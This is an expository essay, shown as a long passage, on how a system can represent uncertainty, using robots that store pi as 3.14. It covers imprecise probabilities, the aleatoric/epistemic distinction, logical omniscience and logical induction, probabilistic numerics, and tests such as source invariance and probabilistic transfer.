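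If pi stays outside the state, no number in the filter represents doubt about pi, however wide the distribution over position becomes. People also treat some sentences as certainly true, and the philosopher Isaac Levi called these a person's corpus of knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate the mix of colours assumes that they see the colours correctly. Unlike the filter, that person could start to doubt their assumption.

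### Ranges of probability

An engineer who doesn't want to choose one distribution can keep a set of them. Theories of imprecise probability model belief this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a definite probability for every claim, and the committee together represents one person's state of belief.

For the interval robot, the set would contain every probability distribution over positions between 62.8 and 63.0 m. Some distributions put all the probability short of the line at 62.9 m and others put it all beyond, so the probability that the robot has passed the line ranges from 0 to 1. For a line at 62.7 m, the probability is 1 under every distribution. The disagreement between speed and travel time also disappears, because every distribution over speeds corresponds to one over travel times, and the set includes them all.

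The range of probabilities can change while the range of values stays the same. Suppose the engineer learns that the robot is at least as likely to be in the lower half of its range as in the upper half. The range of values is still 62.8 to 63.0 m, but the probability that the robot has passed the line now lies between 0 and 0.5.

Such ranges can also come from exact probabilities. Suppose the wheel estimate and the laser are each within 10 cm of the truth 90% of the time, and nobody knows whether their errors are related. Then the probability that both are within 10 cm is between 80% and 90%. The usual assumption of independence gives 81%, close to the bottom of that range.

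The philosopher James Joyce argues for imprecise probabilities by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses has a lot of evenly balanced evidence, while someone who knows nothing about a coin has none. An exact probability of heads would be 0.5 in both cases, but a set of distributions can give 0.5 for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. The statistician Peter Walley holds that with little or no information, we can't expect reasoning to pick out a most probable hypothesis. An exact probability always makes at least one side of a bet acceptable, whereas a person with a range of probabilities can reasonably turn down both.

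Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence changes the probability. If someone starts with an even spread over the unknown coin's possible biases, a single head raises the probability of another head from 1/2 to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to about 0.505. A robot could store this difference without using ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin. It adds that the width of a range is a poor measure of the amount of evidence, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave the range wide.

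Updating is a further difficulty. If the robot at the door starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that the door is open, the first reading leaves that range unchanged, because no number of readings can move a probability of 0 or 1. The push narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1, and the second reading then raises the lower end to 0.92. If the robot starts with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the same three steps lead to a range of 0.94 to 0.998. To learn from its sensor alone, the robot has to start with a range narrower than 0 to 1, so its engineer still has to make an assumption.

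Levi also distinguishes between a person who has a definite credence but can't state it exactly and a person who has no definite credence at all. It is hard to tell which is true of a person, but easier with a robot. A robot that stores 0.5137 and displays "40% to 60%" clearly has a definite credence, while one that stores only the two limits does not.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from knowing too little, and more data should reduce it. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that in practice "epistemic" mostly refers to the parameters of a trained model.

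To measure the aleatoric and epistemic parts of uncertainty, researchers often train several neural networks on the same task and compare their answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for two possible answers is 1 bit if the chances are even and 0 if one answer is certain. The entropy of the networks' average answer is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks judge whether the robot has passed the line. If both answer 50%, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one answers 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. *probly* (2026) describes this split as standard practice.

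Critics disagree even about that second case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one giving a probability of 0% and the other 100%. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain. They also report experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across twelve methods. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the confusion to using two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, can refer to the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training.

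*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a constructed example that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can also contradict the usual definition. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The label to be predicted comes from another place, where it is always the coin's result. Under the usual measure, the whole 1 bit of uncertainty is epistemic, yet no amount of data from the first place reduces it, while a single observation from the second removes it all. Similarly, a robot with a wrong value for pi cannot detect the error by counting wheel turns, however many it counts, but it can by taking a laser reading against a wall at a known distance.

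Young also proves that disagreement between networks can fall to zero while ignorance remains; ten robots that all store 3.1466, for example, would agree perfectly. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in image classifiers. As the networks grew from about 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, partly because a small group of very confident networks cannot produce every combination of the two measures. Training more networks on the same data raised the epistemic share.

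The distinction still has some use. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what someone would still face if they knew the true probabilities. The idea is clear enough, but where the boundary falls depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is random only for a model that doesn't track the die's exact motion, though they make an exception for quantum events. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, uncertainty about whether the model has the right variables at all, which applies to a filter that leaves pi out of its state.

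Writers use "epistemic" in different senses. Rosa uses it for what the available information leaves open. Some Bayesians use it for all probability. *It's all in your head* (2026), for example, treats every probability as a rational degree of belief, even about dice. In machine learning, it often means a number that a program computes by comparing the outputs of several networks, even if each network's output is 0% or 100%. If the robot never uses that number, its engineers can learn from it that a question is open while the robot acts as though the question were settled.

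## Uncertainty about a number that cannot vary

With the line at 62.9 m, the probability robot answers "50%", which commits it to a probability of one half that pi is at least 3.145. Unlike the size of the robot's wheel, the value of pi could not have been different. Pi is below 3.145 in every possible situation, so under the standard theory of probability, the probability that it is at least 3.145 must be zero.

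That theory has three basic axioms. No probability is below 0. Anything true in every possible situation has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. "Pi is greater than 3.141" is true in every possible situation, so anyone whose credence in it is 0.9 breaks the second axiom. That person should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if pi is greater than 3.141, and would be certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and use them in one of the main arguments for the axioms.

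A person who obeys the axioms of probability must be certain of every truth of logic and mathematics, a requirement known as logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how strange this is with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose that digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since there is no situation in which the first is true and the second false. A proposition can't be more probable than something it implies, so anyone who obeys the axioms must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

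### A bet on a distant digit

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox.

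The robot with the parcel has the same difficulty. At 50%, it should be willing to pay up to $0.50 for more digits of pi, to find out whether it has crossed the line. By the axioms, however, a coherent robot is already certain that it hasn't crossed, so the theory assigns no value to more digits, even though the robot would have to calculate them to obey the theory.

Some philosophers, such as Declan Smithies, accept logical omniscience as a standard of ideal rationality that real people fall short of. They may be right about the ideal, but the standard doesn't help anyone decide how much to bet on the digit.

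### Possible for all a person knows

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He pointed out that someone can know one thing, and know that it implies a second, but still not know the second because they haven't put the two together. So he replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person at a particular time, meaning whatever that person doesn't know to be false. On this view, a mathematical truth has to get probability 1 only once the person knows it.

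This also answers the Dutch book argument. The seller of the 90-cent ticket is certain to lose, but can't tell that from what they know. A similar reply works against a more recent argument for the axioms, based on accuracy. A credence of 1 in "pi is greater than 3.141" is closer to the truth than 0.9 in every possible situation, so 0.9 looks like a mistake. But if we also count situations that the person hasn't ruled out, the claim is false in some of them, and there 0.9 is closer to the truth than 1. Robbie Williams developed an argument of this kind in 2018 for people who are unsure which system of logic is correct.

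The probability robot meets Hacking's standard, if we can speak of what a robot knows. Its program has ruled out only values below 3.14 and above 3.15, and the weights on the remaining values add up to 1.

But the standard is easy to meet. A probability of 2% or 99% would meet it just as well, and a person who never thinks anything through can give almost any probability to almost any theorem and still meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's relax the rules until someone finds a proof but don't determine what the probability should be before then.

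Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) builds the limits on a person's reasoning into the probabilities. The person works with a limited stock of sentences, and the probabilities only have to respect the deductions available within that stock. Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so 1/230 is a reasonable starting probability. If the person then checks that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, the probability rises to about 1/61. Each probability was reasonable when the person held it, even though the number hasn't changed and the person has made no new observation. The weakness is that someone has to choose the stock of sentences, and a different choice can lead to a different probability for the same claim.

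### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* asks what would make a whole series of such probabilities reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, a reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process publishes proofs.

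Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Their criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

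They prove that a program can meet this criterion and call anything that meets it a logical inductor. Their program combines the traders into one large trader and searches each day for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. For such prices to exist, the traders' orders have to vary smoothly with price. Otherwise a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above.

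"Logical Induction" considers digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits in time. Sentence *n* is the claim that the *n*th of these digits is a 7. If no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit in the long run by repeatedly selling shares. Each sentence's price later goes to $1 or $0, once there has been enough time to compute the digit. The prices for the ten possible values of a digit also come to total about $1, because if they totaled $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each at a sure profit without knowing the digit.

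So the prices must approach 10%, or some efficient strategy would win unlimited money by trading against them. For Hacking, 10% was only one permissible opinion among many. A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to true statements before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

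These guarantees only cover the long run, and the prices can be absurd on any given day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the series would still meet the criterion. Before the inductor has learned how "and" works, it might put a probability of 12% on two claims together and 1% on one of them alone. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and no program can compute how long it will take to become accurate. It also can't direct its effort towards one question, so it wouldn't solve Savage's problem of whether to compute the digit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with an agent that faces one decision after another, including bets on digits of pi. The agent keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses about which choices bring rewards, and follows those whose predicted rewards arrive. This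 theory is also about endless sequences, while the robot on the track has a question about only one line.

### Ignorance of what a sentence expresses

Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), keeps the standard axioms and denies that anyone doubts a mathematical truth. He takes a proposition to be the set of possible situations in which it is true. "Pi is greater than 3.141" and "1 + 1 = 2" are true in all possible situations, so on his view they express the same proposition, and everybody believes it. A person can, however, fail to know that the sentence "pi is greater than 3.141" expresses this proposition. Words could have meant something else, so what the sentence expresses is an ordinary fact about the world, and a credence of 0.9 in that fact breaks no axiom.

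The main objection, which Hartry Field pressed, is that a coherent person who understands the words must still be certain. If someone knows what "pi", "greater than" and each numeral mean, and how the meanings combine, then the sentence expresses a truth in every possible situation consistent with what they know. Stalnaker answers that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. A student may know the definition of pi in one compartment and the rules of arithmetic in another, and a calculation brings them together. That is plausible about people, but it gives up the single coherent set of credences that the view was meant to save. The view also implies that an English and a German schoolchild who learn the same fact about pi learn different things, each about their own language.

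A robot's uncertainty about a digit of pi can be treated as uncertainty about what a program will print. The output depends on the program's code and on whether the hardware works, and both could have been otherwise. An engineer can be 90% sure that the next digit on the screen will be a 5 without doubting anything about pi. But the robot on the track needs an estimate of how far it has gone, not a prediction of what its screen will show. To use the printed digits to calculate that distance, it has to assume that the program computes pi.

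### Distributions over the results of calculations

Probabilistic numerics is a branch of computing that attaches probability distributions to the results of calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues see it as close in spirit to their own work, but it deals with one numerical question at a time and already provides practical tools.

Pi is a convenient example because it equals the area under the curve 4/(1 + x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. A program can calculate the curve's height at a few points, but it must assume something about the heights in between. A method that the statistician Persi Diaconis discussed in 1988 assumes that the height varies like a random walk, which takes a small random step up or down at every moment. The program keeps only the random walks that pass through the calculated heights. On average these follow straight lines from point to point, and the area under those lines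 is the estimate. The standard deviation measures how much the area varies from walk to walk.

With heights at 11 evenly spaced points, and the size of the random steps fitted to those heights, the estimate of pi is 3.140 with a standard deviation of 0.019. The probability that pi is at least 3.145, which would mean the robot has passed the line, is then about 40%. With 101 points, the estimate is 3.1416 with a standard deviation of 0.0006, and the probability falls to about one in 100 million. Guaranteed bounds from the same 101 heights can be much looser. If the program uses only the fact that the curve falls steadily from left to right, the bounds are 3.131 and 3.152, so the interval robot would still answer "undetermined".

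Critics object that nothing here is random. The program gets the same heights and the same area every time it runs, and pi is a fixed number. By contrast, a program can estimate pi by scattering 10,000 random points over a square and counting how many fall inside a quarter circle. That estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.016, which describes how much it varies from one run to the next.

The usual reply is that probability can measure a lack of information as well as a frequency. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that people bet on single events, such as Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, although introductory courses often dismiss the probabilities of such events as meaningless. It concludes that these events must have probabilities of another kind, which can differ from person to person. People could bet on the area under a curve in the same way.

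That reply justifies using a probability but not the particular numbers. The programmer typed in the formula 4/(1 + x²), which fixes the whole curve and rules out every one of the random walks. The distribution therefore describes what someone could conclude from the 101 heights without seeing the formula. It can also be a poor guide to the actual error. With 11 points the estimate is off by 0.0017, less than a tenth of the stated standard deviation, because the real curve is much smoother than a random walk. Assuming a smooth curve would narrow the distribution, but the user would then have to defend that assumption.

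### Using 3.14 without believing it

Engineers also round pi when they know more digits than they need, as NASA's navigators do when they stop at 15 decimals. Rayman notes that the missing digits would change the calculated length of the equator by about the size of a molecule. Even for a circle as large as the known universe, 37 decimals would give the circumference to within the width of a hydrogen atom.

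L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing something from accepting it. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't do at will. To accept something is to choose a policy of using it as a premise. Michael Bratman adds that acceptance can vary with the task, while belief shouldn't. Someone planning building work who worries about money may assume, for planning purposes, that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range, without believing it. An engineer who calculates a wheel's circumference with 3.14 accepts, for that purpose, that pi is 3.14. An hour later, the same engineer may use 15 decimals for a spacecraft without having learned anything new about pi.

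The engineer and the tolerance robot differ when asked whether pi is greater than 3.14. The engineer says yes at once, because the engineer believes pi differs from the working figure. The robot has only the working figure, so it compares its stored 3.14 with 3.14 and answers no. It would be generous to say even that the robot accepts 3.14, since the designer accepted that figure and the robot could not have chosen another.

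The designers of the other two robots aren't in doubt about pi either. An engineer who gives the interval robot the bounds 3.14 and 3.15 knows that pi is below 3.145, so the robot isn't passing on the engineer's uncertainty when it answers "undetermined". The engineer's credence that pi is at least 3.145 is practically 0, so if the probability robot's 50% is anyone's credence, it is the robot's own. With a sensor reading, we could suspect that the machine was only reporting what its makers didn't know, but here the makers know the answer.

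### Digits not yet computed

Suppose the interval robot also has a routine for computing pi to any accuracy but hasn't run it. On Hacking's view it is as unsure as before, because it hasn't ruled anything out. Garrabrant and colleagues also separate what a reasoner already knows from what it could infer. Most people know straight away that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long row of ones joined by plus signs adds up to an even number.

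Yet people often need a moment to produce something they know. Many would have to recite their phone number from the beginning to give its sixth digit, and we wouldn't say that they had been unsure of it. It is hard to distinguish reciting from counting by saying that one retrieves a stored answer and the other produces a new one. The most compact way to store a million digits of pi, for example, is a short program that computes them.

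How the robot uses the routine is a better guide. If an "undetermined" result makes it compute more digits before it answers, the open question affects what happens inside the machine, and it makes sense to call the robot unsure until it has the digits. If the program never calls the routine, the robot is like a person who keeps a book of tables on the shelf but never opens it. The answer is within reach, but it doesn't affect anything the person thinks or does. Speed also matters, because a robot that always gets the digits within a microsecond, before any decision depends on them, behaves exactly like one that had them all along.

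### Calibration with one constant

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of being right, so that 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence are true. A single claim about pi is either true or false, so that one result can't show whether 50% confidence in it was calibrated.

Repeating the claim doesn't help, because if the probability robot makes its trip 100 times and answers "50%" each time, it has passed the line on none of the trips. Moving the line doesn't help either, because the robot's actual distance is always 62.83 m. It has passed every line to which it gives a probability above about 84%, such as 90%, and none to which it gives a lower probability, such as 80%. If the lines are evenly spaced between 62.8 and 63.0 m, its average confidence is 50% and about 16% of its claims are true.

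But all these claims depend on one fact. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an extreme case, with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each group has its own remote digit of pi, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each new group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the share of true sentences swings back and forth forever, and the reasoner's record looks terrible most of the time even though its probabilities are right. A good record can mislead as well. Someone who gets too few of their "80%" claims right can improve the figure by adding a few claims they are sure of and labelling those 80% too.

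Calibration makes more sense for a method applied to many numbers. One such method keeps the first two decimals of a constant, as the robot does with 3.14, and gives a 50% probability that the true value lies in the upper half of the remaining range. For pi, *e*, the natural logarithm of 2, and the square roots of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the true value lies in the upper half in five of the ten cases, which is a perfect score, though partly by luck. This result justifies the even spread for unfamiliar constants, which the single case of pi could not do, but the method is of no use to anyone who knows the third decimal of pi.

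## Telling represented uncertainty from a built-in margin

The interval robot puts its distance at 31.4 to 31.5 m after 50 turns, 62.8 to 63.0 m after 100, and 125.6 to 126.0 m after 200. The range widens as the robot travels, as it would if the robot were gradually losing track of its position. But it is always the midpoint plus or minus about 0.16%, so anyone who knows the midpoint can calculate the range.

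Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, discuss a similar case. A system estimates distances and always attaches a margin of 10%, so 10 m comes with a range of 9 to 11 m, and 15 m with a range of 13.5 to 16.5 m. They argue that no test could distinguish this system from one that stores only the single estimates. The argument goes roughly like this:

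1. The estimate fixes the range. If the estimate is 10 m, the range is 9 to 11 m, in fog or in sunshine.
2. So "9 to 11" carries the same information as "10", and whatever changes one changes the other in step.
3. Whatever the first system does with its range, the second can also do, by adding 10% at a later stage, for example when it decides whether to brake.
4. The two systems therefore respond identically to everything, and an experimenter has nothing to tell them apart by.

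They make a similar point about a normal distribution whose standard deviation never changes. Suppose a system's response always equals its estimate squared, plus 1. The system might be squaring every possible value and averaging the results, which gives the same answer when the standard deviation is 1. Or it might have no distribution and just follow the rule "square the estimate and add 1".

Lippl and colleagues accept that a system could represent a constant level of uncertainty, but they leave such cases out of their theory because they want experiments to be able to refute it. A fixed margin could therefore still represent uncertainty, even though experiments couldn't test whether it does.

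We can also read a robot's program, and the interval robot's contains two numbers. But an engineer could replace "9 to 11" with "10" and a later instruction to add 10%, and the robot would behave exactly as before. If this edit removed a state of uncertainty, that state had made no difference to the robot's behaviour. A functionalist would find that hard to accept, though someone who thinks uncertainty depends on which symbols are in memory might accept it.

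### Why almost anything can look probabilistic

Suppose a neuron fires faster the faster a car approaches. It seems to represent a single speed, but a scientist who knew how noisy the neuron was could use its firing rate to work out a probability for every possible speed. If that were enough to make a representation probabilistic, every representation would be, a result Lippl and colleagues call pan-probabilism. Even the tolerance robot's 62.8 m would represent a distribution, because an engineer who knew how far off 3.14 might be could derive one from it. But if a system had to contain the mathematics of probability, almost no animal would represent probabilities, and people would do so only while calculating them.

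A middle course is to check whether a system uses its states roughly as the rules of probability require. But applying these rules requires assumptions about how the data arise, called a generative model, and almost any behaviour fits the rules under some set of assumptions. Lippl and colleagues call this problem model indeterminacy. For example, averaging ten readings of a car's speed is ordinary arithmetic, but it also gives the most probable speed if the errors follow a normal distribution.

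The same goes for rules of thumb that do take account of uncertainty. A pedestrian might take a weighted average of the measured speed and the usual speed on that road, giving the usual speed a weight of a/(1 + a), where a is larger in bad conditions. Someone could think of this rule without knowing probability theory, yet it gives the most probable speed if we assume that speeds on the road vary around the usual one with a variance of 1 and that measurement errors have a variance of a.

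Statisticians reason with probabilities from models they know to be wrong, and a pedestrian who has only ever crossed city streets might reason well about a country road while assuming the wrong car speeds. These examples count against requiring a robot's assumptions to be correct before treating its error margin as represented uncertainty.

It can also be unclear what a state represents, a problem that Lippl and colleagues call representational indeterminacy. Someone who leaves more room for cars at night may be less sure of the cars' speed, or may only have learned to leave more room in the dark. A brain state that tracked only darkness could produce the same behaviour. The same question applies to Nav2's wider tolerance for a robot that has stopped making progress.

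### Varying the cause of uncertainty

An experimenter can test whether a state represents uncertainty or only darkness by using a second cause of uncertainty, such as rain. Suppose a person's estimates of speed are equally unreliable on a dry, dark evening and a bright, rainy afternoon. A state that represents uncertainty should be the same on both occasions, a property called source invariance, while a state that represents darkness should differ. Lippl and colleagues also require the state to be specific, so that uncertainty about a car's speed is separate from uncertainty about its distance.

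Source invariance is useful to an animal as well as to scientists. An animal with a single signal for uncertainty could use it in every task, whereas one with separate signals for rain and darkness would have to learn, in each task, how to respond to every combination of the two.

Suppose engineers extend the interval robot to allow for a worn wheel and a slippery floor. A worn wheel is up to 0.5% smaller, so the robot travels up to 0.5% less distance with each rotation. Slipping on a wet floor can also shorten the distance by up to 0.5%. The program counts the wheel's hours of use, reads a moisture sensor and multiplies the lower bound by 0.995 for each problem.

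| Conditions | Distance after 100 turns (m) | Width of the range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| New wheel, dry floor | 62.80 to 63.00 | 0.20 |
| Worn wheel, dry floor | 62.48 to 63.00 | 0.52 |
| New wheel, wet floor | 62.48 to 63.00 | 0.52 |
| Worn wheel, wet floor | 62.17 to 63.00 | 0.83 |

If the program takes a laser reading whenever the range is wider than 0.5 m, it will take one whether a worn wheel or a wet floor widened the range, and the range doesn't show which it was. A robot with the instruction "if the floor is wet, take a laser reading" also takes one on a wet floor, but not in response to a worn wheel.

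An engineer could add another instruction for worn wheels, and the two robots would then behave alike in all four conditions, so telling them apart would take a new source of error. Suppose the turn counter may have missed a turn, and both programs receive this information. The upper bound rises to 63.63 m and the range becomes 0.83 m wide. The first robot takes a laser reading without any new instruction, while the second carries on. Lippl and colleagues set no minimum number of sources, but the evidence gets stronger with each one, especially if the sources have little else in common.

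Source invariance has a drawback, though. A robot that kept only the range couldn't tell whether it needed a new wheel because the old one was worn or should drive more slowly because the floor was wet. Lippl and colleagues therefore treat source invariance as a matter of degree. A state may carry some information about the cause and still mainly represent uncertainty, if the uncertainty is easier to read from it than the cause.

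Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, reach a similar position from the criteria that neuroscientists apply to representations in general:

- Sensitivity: the state changes when the uncertainty changes.
- Specificity: the state still tracks the uncertainty when a possible stand-in, such as darkness, stays the same.
- Invariance: the state doesn't change when something irrelevant changes and the uncertainty stays the same.
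- Functionality: the state affects behaviour.

Uncertainty is harder to study than most things the brain represents because it is a property of an observer's beliefs, not of the world. A scientist can measure the angle of a line on a screen, but has to estimate a monkey's uncertainty about that angle from the picture's quality or the monkey's behaviour. Walker and colleagues add that claims about representation are ultimately causal, while most of the studies report correlations. Robots are easier to study in both respects because an engineer can look up the stored range, then edit it and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

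### An experiment on monkeys' visual cortex

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, tested source invariance in macaque monkeys. They showed the monkeys moving stripes and used electrodes to record single neurons in V1 and V2, two early visual areas of the brain. Many of these neurons respond most strongly to stripes at a particular angle.

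The experimenters made the angle harder to judge by lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% and by mixing in stripes at other angles. Five levels of mixing and two levels of contrast gave ten conditions. They hypothesized that a neuron's average response represents the angle, while the uncertainty is represented by variability in the neuron's gain, the factor that scales its response up or down from one presentation to the next.

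In one neuron, lowering the contrast raised this variability from 0.10 to 0.25, and mixing in other angles raised it too. Averaged over all the neurons, variability and uncertainty correlated at 0.80 across the ten conditions. The median correlation for single neurons was lower, at 0.49. Neurons that reacted strongly to low contrast also tended to react strongly to mixed angles (a correlation of 0.69), which suggests that one mechanism responds to both sources of uncertainty.

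There was also some evidence of specificity. Unlike V1 neurons, V2 neurons respond to visual texture, and images with no clear texture raised the variability in V2 but not in V1.

These results are good for sensitivity and encouraging for source invariance, though the study tested only two sources and Hénaff and colleagues describe the invariance as approximate. They estimated the uncertainty from the same neurons' responses, so an independent measure would have made the correlation more convincing. As Lippl and colleagues point out, the study also included no behaviour, so the variability could be a signal that the rest of the brain uses or a side effect that only scientists read.

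### Predicting behaviour on a new task

A state can pass the test of source invariance without involving probabilities, as the widths in the table above do. Some generative model will fit a system's behaviour on one task, so Lippl and colleagues test for probabilities by using that model to predict the system's behaviour on a second task, where the prediction could fail. They call a successful prediction probabilistic transfer.

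They recommend two kinds of calculation for the test. One is marginalization, which means averaging over the possible values of whatever is unknown, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the penalty for an error is the square of a distance in metres. If the distance is certainly 3 m, the penalty is 9. If it has a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, the average penalty is 3² + 1² = 10, and with a standard deviation of 2 m it is 13. Someone who has only seen this penalty in clear weather can predict the average penalty in fog if they reason with probabilities. Without probability theory, they would have no obvious reason to add the square of the standard deviation.

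The other calculation is a change of variables, which turns probabilities for one quantity into probabilities for another, as with the speeds and travel times of the 60 m trip. Suppose x has a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and y is *e* to the power x. The most probable x is 1, but the most probable y is *e* to the power 0.75, or about 2.12, rather than *e*, or about 2.72, because the formula spreads probability more thinly over higher values of y.

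Suppose the probability robot chooses by expected cost, and its engineers reduce the cost of dropping the parcel short from $9 to $3. Driving on after crossing the line still costs $1, so the robot should now drop the parcel if the probability of having crossed is above 75%. On a dry floor, it should therefore drop the parcel for any line before 62.85 m.

After practice on the dry floor, the engineers wet the floor and put the line at 62.70 m. The robot's possible position now ranges from 62.48 to 63.00 m. If the program treats every position in that range as equally likely, the probability that the robot has crossed the line is 58%, so it should drive on. A robot that had only learned "drop the parcel if the line is before 62.85 m" would drop it. The two robots act alike until the uncertainty changes, so a robot that calculates probabilities from a fixed spread could not pass this test either.

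People did something like this in a 2008 experiment by Whiteley and Sahani, cited by Lippl and colleagues. Participants judged which of two images was shifted further to one side, with different rewards for the two answers. They chose almost optimally without immediate feedback from which they could have learned the best choices.

Other calculations that look probabilistic are poor tests of whether uncertainty is represented. Someone who weights two measurements by their reliability, as the Kalman filter does, may be combining probabilities or may just be minimizing a total penalty for disagreeing with either measurement. Both methods give the same answers.

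We also can't settle the matter by checking whether the designers call something a probability distribution. In a variational auto-encoder, a kind of neural network that compresses data, the internal code is a distribution by definition. But Lippl and colleagues report that other researchers got comparable results by replacing the distribution with different ways of smoothing the code, and conclude that the code is arguably not probabilistic. By this standard, the fact that the probability robot's weights add up to 1 doesn't show whether the robot represents a probability.

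A robot that uses intervals would fail these tests too, because an interval has no weights to average. Failing them would show only that its uncertainty isn't probabilistic. The robot can still apply a new formula to its bounds for a new task, such as working out when it will reach a charging station.

### Throughout the system or only at the decision

Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, ask where in the brain uncertainty enters. Their example is a person looking for a bicycle in a crowded parking station at the end of the day. The person may represent uncertainty only about where the bicycle is, which is what matters for the decision, or also about the colours in the dim light, the shapes half hidden behind other bicycles and their own memory of the morning.

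The more thorough approach takes much more computation, but Koblinger and colleagues give four reasons why it could be worthwhile. The same estimates can serve a new task, such as cycling to the exit. New information is easier to combine with old. The person can look where they are most unsure. They can also learn when they never find out the answer, for example if a colleague offers them a lift home before they have found the bicycle.

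The probability robot, as first built, takes the simplest approach, calculating one percentage for one line. A filter that tracked the wheel's size, the slipping and the position together would be more thorough.

Koblinger and colleagues also describe systems that don't represent uncertainty at any stage. The best action depends only on the observations, so with enough training a system could learn which action goes with which observation without ever calculating a probability. Good decisions in one familiar task are therefore weak evidence about whether a system represents uncertainty. Koblinger and colleagues reviewed the behavioural evidence in 2021 and found it insufficient to show that the brain represents uncertainty at every stage.

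Artificial networks can be checked more directly. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained small networks on tasks for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. In one task, a network had to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals whose strengths varied from trial to trial. They then trained separate networks, called probes, on the first network's internal activity to recover either the correct probability distribution or the original signals.

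Kalburge and Lengyel needed both probes because of what they call the readout fallacy. A "copycat" network that copies its input would pass any test that only checks whether a probe can recover the distribution, since a capable probe can calculate it from the raw data. A robot that logged its turn count, the wheel's age and the moisture reading would pass too, even if its program never combined them. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also require a network to discard information that the distribution doesn't need.

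The trained networks did not meet this requirement. In the tasks with two signals, they gave good estimates but kept about as much of the raw input as the copycat. Networks that tracked a changing quantity over 40 time steps discarded some of the raw input, but less than an ideal filter would. The correct distribution was also harder to read from these networks than from the copycat.

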